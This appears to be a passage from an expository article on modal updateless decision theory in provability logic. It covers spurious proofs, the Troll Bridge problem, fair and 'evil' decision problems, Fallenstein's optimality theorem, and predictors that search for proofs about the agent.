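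- P₁ = a₁ ∧ ¬□¬a₁
- P₂ = a₂
- P₃ = a₁ ∧ □¬a₁

A program that always takes action 1 gets the best outcome, because PA doesn't prove that it does anything else. Modal UDT takes action 2. If the search checks action 1 first, the levels are as follows:

| Level | First implication found | Action | □¬A₁ | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | action 1 → outcome 1 | 1 | true | 3 |
| 1 | action 2 → outcome 1 | 2 | false | 2 |
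| 2 and up | action 2 → outcome 2 | 2 | false | 2 |

The agent takes action 1 only at level 0, where □¬A₁ is true, so PA proves that action 1 leads to the worst outcome. PA doesn't prove ¬A₁, because ¬A₁ fails at level 0. Under the repaired definition, the worst outcome therefore counts as a genuine consequence of action 1, and outcome 2 counts as a genuine consequence of action 2. The case is fully informative and modal UDT counts as optimal, although intuitively action 1 would have been better.

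We can also get this from Löb's theorem, by proving A₁ → □¬A₁. Assume that PA proves this implication. Then PA proves A₁ → U₃, because U₃ is A₁ ∧ □¬A₁. Suppose that the agent takes action 1. PA proves A₂ → U₂, so the search stops there at the latest, and PA must prove A₁ → U₁ or A₁ → U₂ for the agent to have taken action 1. But PA also proves A₁ → U₃, and only one outcome can occur, so PA proves ¬A₁. This shows that if A₁ → □¬A₁ is provable, it is true, and by Löb's theorem it is provable.

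The agent takes action 1 only where PA "proves" that it won't. Playing chicken creates these situations, which keep the agent from ruling out an action but may be poor evidence of what the action would lead to.

Searching in a stronger theory helps only with the right search order:

| Theory the agent searches | Action 1 checked first | Action 2 checked first |
|---|---|---|
| PA | takes action 2 | takes action 2 |
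| PA+1 or any stronger PA+n | takes action 1, gets the best outcome | takes action 2 |

If the agent uses PA+1 and tries action 1 first, it takes action 1 at levels 0 and 1. At level 1, □¬A₁ is already false and action 1 gives the best outcome. PA+1 excludes level 0, so it proves that action 1 leads to the best outcome. But replacing "PA proves" with "PA+1 proves" in P₁ and P₃ gives a corresponding problem against this agent. The agent then takes action 1 at levels 0 and 1, getting the worst outcome both times, and takes action 2 from level 2 on.

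LaVictoire suggested a broader definition, in which a proof of Aᵢ → Uⱼ may use additional true assumptions, such as the consistency of PA, as long as they don't rule out action i. This wouldn't change the verdict on the original PA-based agent, which takes action 1 only at level 0, where the outcome is the worst.

### The troll under the bridge

Abram Demski's *Troll Bridge* describes a similar problem and credits the results to Sam Eisenstat. An agent like modal UDT can cross a bridge or stay. Staying pays 0. Crossing pays 10 unless PA is inconsistent, in which case a troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets −10. Suppose PA proves that crossing pays −10, and the agent crosses anyway. It must have found a proof that crossing pays something else, so PA is inconsistent and the troll blows up the bridge. By Löb's theorem, PA proves that crossing pays −10, so the agent stays.

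The structure is the same as in Fallenstein's problem, except that the trigger is □⊥ for the troll and □¬a₁ for Fallenstein's universe. If modal UDT checks crossing first, it crosses at level 0, where the bridge blows up, and stays put from level 1 on, just as it took action 1 and then action 2 above. If it checks staying first, it crosses from level 1 on and gets 10. A reader of Demski's post objected that the argument depends on details of the agent's code. Demski replied that this dependence is itself worrying, and that one can adjust the troll to the agent.

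Demski doesn't blame the agent for staying, since it can't prove that PA is consistent. But its certainty that the bridge would blow up seems wrong to him, as if crossing could make arithmetic inconsistent. Some defenders of proof-based decision theory accept this consequence. They told Demski that the agent can sensibly regard the consistency of PA as under its control here, and that the problem is unfair. Demski thinks the force of the example depends almost entirely on whether the agent can sensibly regard consistency this way.

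A version with probabilities is harder to defend. The agent assigns probability zero to anything its logic refutes. It crosses if crossing has probability zero, which is a form of playing chicken, and otherwise maximizes expected utility. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of the zero-probability rule. The same argument makes the agent certain that crossing yields −10, even though it could otherwise treat the troll as a small risk. Even if an explosion had a utility of only −0.000001, the agent would forgo the 10 it could get by crossing safely. So agents of this kind need to play chicken to avoid spurious proofs, but doing so exposes them to the troll.

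### Other ways to evaluate actions

The difficulty also arises outside proof search. In functional decision theory, a relative of UDT that Yudkowsky and Soares described in 2018, an agent considers what would happen if its decision procedure returned an output it doesn't in fact return. Kocurek, in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, notes that this requires a theory of counterpossibles, claims about what would follow from something impossible. Proponents of functional decision theory admit that they have no satisfactory theory of counterpossibles.

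Some proposals still use proofs but take their length into account. A reader of Slepnev's *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* suggested ignoring "if P then Q" when the shortest route to it is a proof that P is false. Slepnev replied that changing the formal system to make some proofs longer could defeat such a test. Scott Garrabrant later conjectured informally that Q is a real consequence of P if "if P then Q" has a much shorter proof than "if P then not Q".

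Eisenstat's *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* gives the original form of Troll Bridge. Action 2 yields 5, and action 1 yields 10 if PA is consistent and 0 otherwise. The agent takes action 1 only if it finds a proof of length at most n that action 1 yields 10. The proof that action 1 doesn't yield 10 is short, and its length grows only logarithmically in n, while any proof that it does yield 10 must be longer than n. So the conjecture gives the wrong answer. Eisenstat attributes this to "causally backwards" reasoning in the short proof, which infers from the action that the proof search succeeded, although the search causes the action.

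An agent could instead learn from experience what its actions pay. But an agent that always takes $5 never sees what $10 would have paid, so the 5-and-10 problem returns, as *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* shows. Trying actions at random fixes this, but Demski's troll can blow up the bridge whenever the agent crosses at random. An agent using logical induction might then cross safely for a long time, collecting 10 each time, until it discovers the Löbian proof and stops crossing.

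Another approach is to imagine only consistent worlds. *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals* (2019) objects to supposing that a function returns b when it really returns a, and suggests changing the agent's past self as well. Jessica Taylor has made a similar proposal, in which a different action implies different source code. A proof that the actual code takes $5 then has no bearing on how much the agent would get by taking $10. But it is hard to say what the world would be like if the agent had different code. An agent that has learned over many rounds to take $10 would have to imagine being built to take $5 despite that experience, and the most plausible world of that kind might have quite different payoffs.

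Demski's *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021) classes modal UDT as an "inferential" theory, one that evaluates an action by adding it to what the agent knows and seeing what follows. Almost any such theory fails on Troll Bridge. The alternative treats beliefs about an action's consequences as basic and requires little more than that they come true when the agent takes the action. A proof that crossing yields −10 then doesn't force the agent to expect −10 from crossing. But according to Demski, if these expectations differ from ordinary conditional expectations, someone can offer the agent a set of bets on which it is sure to lose.

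Demski therefore wants the two kinds of expectation to agree in practice, without computing one from the other. An agent whose expectations for crossing are both 10 could cross safely and would lose no bets. The hard part is explaining how the agent would come to have these expectations.

Demski illustrates this with a repeated Newcomb's problem in which one box holds $1 and the other holds up to $10. The agent starts out believing that its choice can't affect the boxes. It takes one box as an experiment and gets $10, but concludes that both boxes would have paid $11. It didn't take both, so nothing corrects this belief. Demski suggests cancelling all bets about actions that the agent doesn't take, so that bets on the untested belief can't make money. This requires bets whose value can't be determined by a proof like the one in Troll Bridge, and Demski had not found a way to construct them.

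## Fair problems, the optimality theorem and its limits

One way to judge modal UDT is to compare its results with those of other programs on the same problem, but this only makes sense for some problems. A predictor could put $1,000,000 in a box for every agent except those that run UDT, and UDT would then do badly however well it chose. Fallenstein therefore asked how modal UDT does on "fair" problems, where the outcome depends only on the agent's action and not on how the agent arrived at it.

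### Which problems are fair

Let a and b be the actions of two agents, each written as a list of formulas. A decision problem P is fair, or "provably extensional", if GL proves

(a ↔ b) → (P(a) ↔ P(b)).

Here a ↔ b means that each formula in one list has the same truth value as its counterpart in the other. So if the two agents take the same action, they get the same outcome.

A problem is fair if none of its action variables occur inside a box. The outcome at each level then depends only on the action at that level, so two agents that take the same action at a level get the same outcome there. For example, Newcomb's problem with a predictor that runs the agent, (⊥, a₁, a₂, ⊥), is fair because it contains no boxes.

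A modal box around an action variable can make a problem unfair, because the boxed formula's value depends on lower levels, where two agents that actually take the same action may act differently. Suppose one agent always takes one box and another takes one box exactly when PA is consistent. Since PA is consistent, both take one box, but PA proves this only about the first agent. A predictor that searches for proofs in PA therefore fills the big box for the first agent and leaves it empty for the second.

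### Evil problems

No modal decision theory gets the best attainable outcome on every fair problem. The idea behind this result comes from drnickbone, a user of the discussion site LessWrong. In one of drnickbone's examples, a predictor simulates an agent that uses timeless decision theory (TDT), an earlier theory of Yudkowsky's that resembles UDT. The predictor fills the big box if the simulated agent takes one box. A real TDT agent reasons that its choice will match the simulated one, so it takes one box and gets $1,000,000. Any other agent can take both boxes and get $1,001,000, even though the payoff depends only on which boxes the agent takes.

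Fallenstein showed how to build such an "evil" problem for any modal decision theory T, provided there are at least two actions and two outcomes. Let b be T's action and a the action of the agent that faces the problem. The outcomes are

- F₁(a, b) = ¬(a ↔ b)
- F₂(a, b) = a ↔ b

and ⊥ for all the others. So the agent gets the best outcome if it acts differently from T, and the second best if it does the same as T.

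Although b has to be T's action on the problem we are defining, the definition works because T is fully modalized. The fixed point theorem therefore gives variable-free formulas B for which GL proves Bᵢ ↔ Tᵢ(F(B, B)) for every action i. The evil problem is P(a) = F(a, B), which is fair because a occurs only outside boxes. T's action on it is B, so T gets the second-best outcome. A program that always takes some other action gets the best one.

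For modal UDT with two actions and two outcomes, F(B, B) reduces to (⊥, ⊤) because T always matches itself. B is therefore what modal UDT does in a universe where the second-best outcome always occurs. The table assumes that the search checks action 1 first. It also shows how a version of modal UDT that searches in PA+1 performs on the same problem.

| Level | Action of PA-based agent (B) | Its outcome | Action of PA+1-based agent | Its outcome |
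|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | second best | 1 | second best |
| 1 | 2 | second best | 1 | best |
| 2 | 1 | second best | 1 | second best |
| 3 and up | 1 | second best | 2 | best |

The PA-based agent takes action 1 and gets the second-best outcome. The PA+1-based agent takes action 2 and gets the best one, but it has an evil problem of its own.

A commenter on Fallenstein's post objected to comparisons of this kind, discussing a similar case in which an agent using causal decision theory does better than a UDT agent. The commenter argued that the problem amounts to a computational question slightly too hard for the UDT agent, while its rival has unlimited time to compute. On this view, the rival does better because it knows more, not because it is wiser, and the UDT agent would do equally well if it were told what the rival decides.

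This fits the example above. A program that always takes action 2 does no reasoning, but we can't know that it will win without knowing that PA-based modal UDT takes action 1. PA can't prove this, because it is false at level 1. The objection suggests asking how well modal UDT does once it can prove enough, though it doesn't give us a theory that is best on every fair problem.

Choosing at random doesn't get around evil problems either. In another of drnickbone's examples, the predictor puts $1,000,000 in whichever of ten boxes an agent with a given theory is least likely to take. If boxes tie, it uses the one with the lowest number. No matter how such an agent randomizes, its chance of winning is at most 10%, while an agent with a different theory can work out where the money is.

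All these comparisons replace the agent with a different one. *Third-person counterfactuals* instead considers what the same agent would have got from another action. By that standard, T could not have done better, since it would match itself whatever it did.

### The optimality theorem

Fallenstein proved that for every fair problem there is a true formula φ, without variables, such that modal UDT gets the best attainable outcome if it searches for proofs in PA+φ (PA with φ as an extra axiom). PA+φ proves ψ exactly when PA proves φ → ψ, so we can still write this agent in GL by replacing each □ψ in the search with □(φ → ψ).

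The proof uses the true map from actions to outcomes:

1. For each action i, consider the program that always takes it. Let f(i) be the outcome this program gets. Because the problem is fair, any agent that in fact takes action i also gets outcome f(i).
2. Outcomes are numbered from best to worst, so the best attainable outcome is the smallest value of f. Call it j\*, and let i\* be the first action that leads to it.
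3. Let φ be the conjunction, over all actions i, of the formulas for "the program that always takes action i gets outcome f(i)". All of these are true, so φ is true.
4. If modal UDT takes action i\*, it acts like the program that always takes i\*. By fairness it gets the same outcome, which according to φ is j\*. This reasoning works inside PA+φ, so PA+φ proves "if the agent takes action i\*, outcome j\* follows".
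5. The search therefore stops at this implication or an earlier one. Suppose it stops at "action i leads to outcome j". Then the agent takes action i. Since PA+φ proves only truths, it really does get outcome j.
6. The search goes through outcomes from best to worst, so j is no worse than j\*. It can't be better, because no agent can get a better outcome than j\*. So the agent gets j\*.

The theorem is compatible with the result on evil problems because φ can differ between problems. Every choice of φ gives a version of modal UDT with its own evil problem, and doing well on that problem requires a different φ. Fallenstein, Soares and the philosopher Kenny Easwaran had already proved a version of the theorem for agents that only search for proofs up to some length.

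The theorem may seem to make the agent's task too easy, because φ gives the agent the outcome of every action. Two improvements make the theorem more informative.

The first came from Paul Christiano, who suggested comparing modal UDT with any given rival. Suppose that φ is true and PA+φ proves that the rival takes action i on a fair problem and gets outcome j. Then modal UDT searching in PA+φ gets an outcome at least as good as j. By fairness, PA+φ also proves that modal UDT will get j if it takes action i. Modal UDT searches through outcomes from best to worst, so it stops at this proof or at an earlier one for an outcome at least as good.

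The original theorem is the special case where the rival is a program that always takes the best action. This also means that φ only has to state what the best action leads to.

The second improvement, which Fallenstein and Marcello Herreshoff found, removes the need for a special axiom for each problem. Modal UDT searching for proofs in PA+n gets the best attainable outcome on any fair problem if n is large enough. The truth value of φ eventually settles, so φ is true from some level n upwards, and PA+n proves it, as does any stronger system, such as PA+(n+1).

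We can find a sufficient n from the problem itself. If the boxes in a formula without variables are nested at most n deep, its value is constant from level n on. The PA-based agent's evil problem depends on B₁, which is equivalent to □⊥ ∨ ¬□□⊥. The boxes in this formula are nested two deep, so PA+2 must be enough, although the table shows that PA+1 also works. No single n works for every fair problem, because the agent that uses PA+n has its own evil problem.

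Fallenstein also checked that the result should hold for a version of modal UDT with an explicit rule for playing chicken.

The theorem requires GL to prove that the problem is fair. It isn't enough that the outcome in fact depends only on the action. In Fallenstein's problem, action 1 leads to the best outcome unless PA proves that the agent won't take it. PA proves only truths, so every agent that takes action 1 gets the best outcome, and every agent that takes action 2 gets the middle one. But GL can't prove this, because an agent that takes action 1 at every level except level 0 gets the worst outcome at level 1, while an agent that always takes action 1 gets the best outcome there. The theorem's conclusion also fails for this problem, since modal UDT doesn't get the best outcome with any PA+n if its search checks action 2 first.

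### A reward that depends on the consistency of PA

Suppose that action 1 leads to the good outcome exactly when PA is consistent, and action 2 leads to it exactly when PA is inconsistent:

- P₁ = (a₁ ∧ ¬□⊥) ∨ (a₂ ∧ □⊥)
- P₂ = (a₁ ∧ □⊥) ∨ (a₂ ∧ ¬□⊥)

This problem is fair, because neither action occurs inside a box. PA is consistent, so action 1 is the better choice, but PA can't prove its own consistency. If the search checks action 1 first, PA-based modal UDT behaves as follows:

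| Level | Action that leads to the good outcome | First implication found | Action | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | action 1 → good | 1 | bad |
| 1 | 1 | action 2 → good | 2 | bad |
| 2 | 1 | action 1 → bad | 1 | good |
| 3 and up | 1 | action 2 → bad | 2 | bad |

The agent takes action 2 and gets the bad outcome. An agent that searches in PA+1 ignores level 0. It takes action 1 at every level, and from level 1 on this leads to the good outcome, so it gets the outcome the theorem guarantees.

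In the table, the agent takes action 2 only at level 1 and from level 3 on, and the outcome is bad at all of these levels. So PA proves "if the agent takes action 2, the bad outcome follows", and the agent acts on this proof. It would take action 2 even if its default were action 1. This contradicts Fallenstein's remark about this problem, in a post on playing chicken, that PA-based modal UDT can't prove what either action leads to and so takes its default action.

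The search order matters here too. If the search checks action 2 first, the agent takes action 2 at levels 0 and 1 and action 1 from level 2 on. PA then proves that action 1 leads to the good outcome, so even the PA-based agent gets that outcome. The default plays no part here either.

Fallenstein used the example to show that provability in PA doesn't always settle what each action would lead to, and that conclusion still holds. If the search checks action 1 first, the agent takes action 1 at level 0, where the outcome is bad, and at level 2, where it is good, so the consequence of action 1 remains ambiguous.

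### Predictors that use proofs

LaVictoire calls fair problems "truly one-player" games, because the universe only runs the agent. If the universe also searches for proofs about the agent, the optimality theorem does not apply.

LaVictoire and Herreshoff worked out a simple example with two universes. In each, the agent can do a or not, and the outcome is either good or bad:

- In universe 1, the outcome is good exactly when PA proves that the agent does a (□a).
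- In universe 2, the outcome is good exactly when PA proves that the agent doesn't do a (□¬a).

No modal decision theory gets the good outcome in both universes, even though a program that always takes action *a* gets it in universe 1 and a program that never takes *a* gets it in universe 2. To get it in both, a theory would have to take *a* at every level in universe 1 and at no level in universe 2. But at level 0 every boxed formula is true, so a fully modalized theory acts the same way there in both universes.

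LaVictoire's proof reaches the same conclusion through Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. If the theory succeeded in both universes, PA would prove that the theory acts differently in the two. But PA also proves that if PA is inconsistent, the theory acts the same way in both. PA would therefore prove its own consistency, which is impossible.

Modal UDT, with a checked first, does this:

| Level | Universe 1: action | Universe 1: outcome | Universe 2: action | Universe 2: outcome |
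|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | a | good | a | good |
| 1 | a | good | a | bad |
| 2 and up | a | good | not a | bad |

In universe 2 the agent refrains from a, but it gets the bad outcome because PA can't prove that it refrains. Giving the agent a stronger theory doesn't help, because each of its proof searches is still a boxed formula and so succeeds at level 0.

One possible solution is to give the predictor a stronger theory. A commenter on *PA+100 cannot always predict modal UDT* suggested that if the two universes use PA+100 instead of PA, one agent can get the good outcome in both. The commenter added that for N actions, each with a universe that rewards it, PA+M should be enough if M is at least N − 1.

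But this doesn't seem to work. A predictor that uses PA+M only considers levels from M upwards, so up to and including level M it "proves" everything, and the outcome is good in all of these universes. The agent can't tell the universes apart at those levels, so it does the same thing in all of them. For PA+M to prove different actions in different universes, however, the agent would already have to act differently at level M.

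*PA+100 cannot always predict modal UDT* itself concerns a conjecture of LaVictoire's about an "escalating" version of modal UDT. This agent moves to a stronger theory with each new proof search, which lets the later searches prove that the earlier ones failed. LaVictoire conjectured that a predictor whose theory is stronger than all of these would always be right about the agent, and that the agent would take the best action given a correct prediction. Both parts are false. In each counterexample, action 2 pays 5, and the payoff of action 1 depends on whether the predictor proves that the agent takes action 2:

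| | Action 1 if the predictor proves action 2 | Action 1 otherwise | What the agent does | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First case | 10 | 0 | takes action 2, gets 5 | PA+100 can't prove that the agent takes action 2 |
| Second case | 0 | 10 | takes action 2, gets 5 | a program that always takes action 1 gets 10 |

In the first case, the agent still takes action 1 at level 100, so PA+100 can't rule out action 1. The second case is Fallenstein's problem about a confident wrong answer, with a stronger predictor. The post suggests that a predictor might always succeed if its theory included all true arithmetical statements up to some degree of complexity.

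The same difficulty arises in games where agents reason about each other, such as the Prisoner's Dilemma between modal agents. Arbital's *Modal combat* gives the example of TrollBot, which cooperates with an opponent exactly when PA proves that the opponent cooperates with DefectBot. To get TrollBot's cooperation, an agent has to cooperate with DefectBot and accept the worst payoff there, so no agent can do as well as possible against both. A researcher commenting on the page concluded that there is probably no "deeply useful" form of optimality for these agents, and now studies decision theory mainly with logical induction, which is less restrictive than provability logic.

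LaVictoire was unhappy with the name "modal UDT" because updateless decision theory is supposed to do well when others predict the agent, and the result with two universes shows that the modal version doesn't always do so. But LaVictoire noted that the name was already becoming entrenched.
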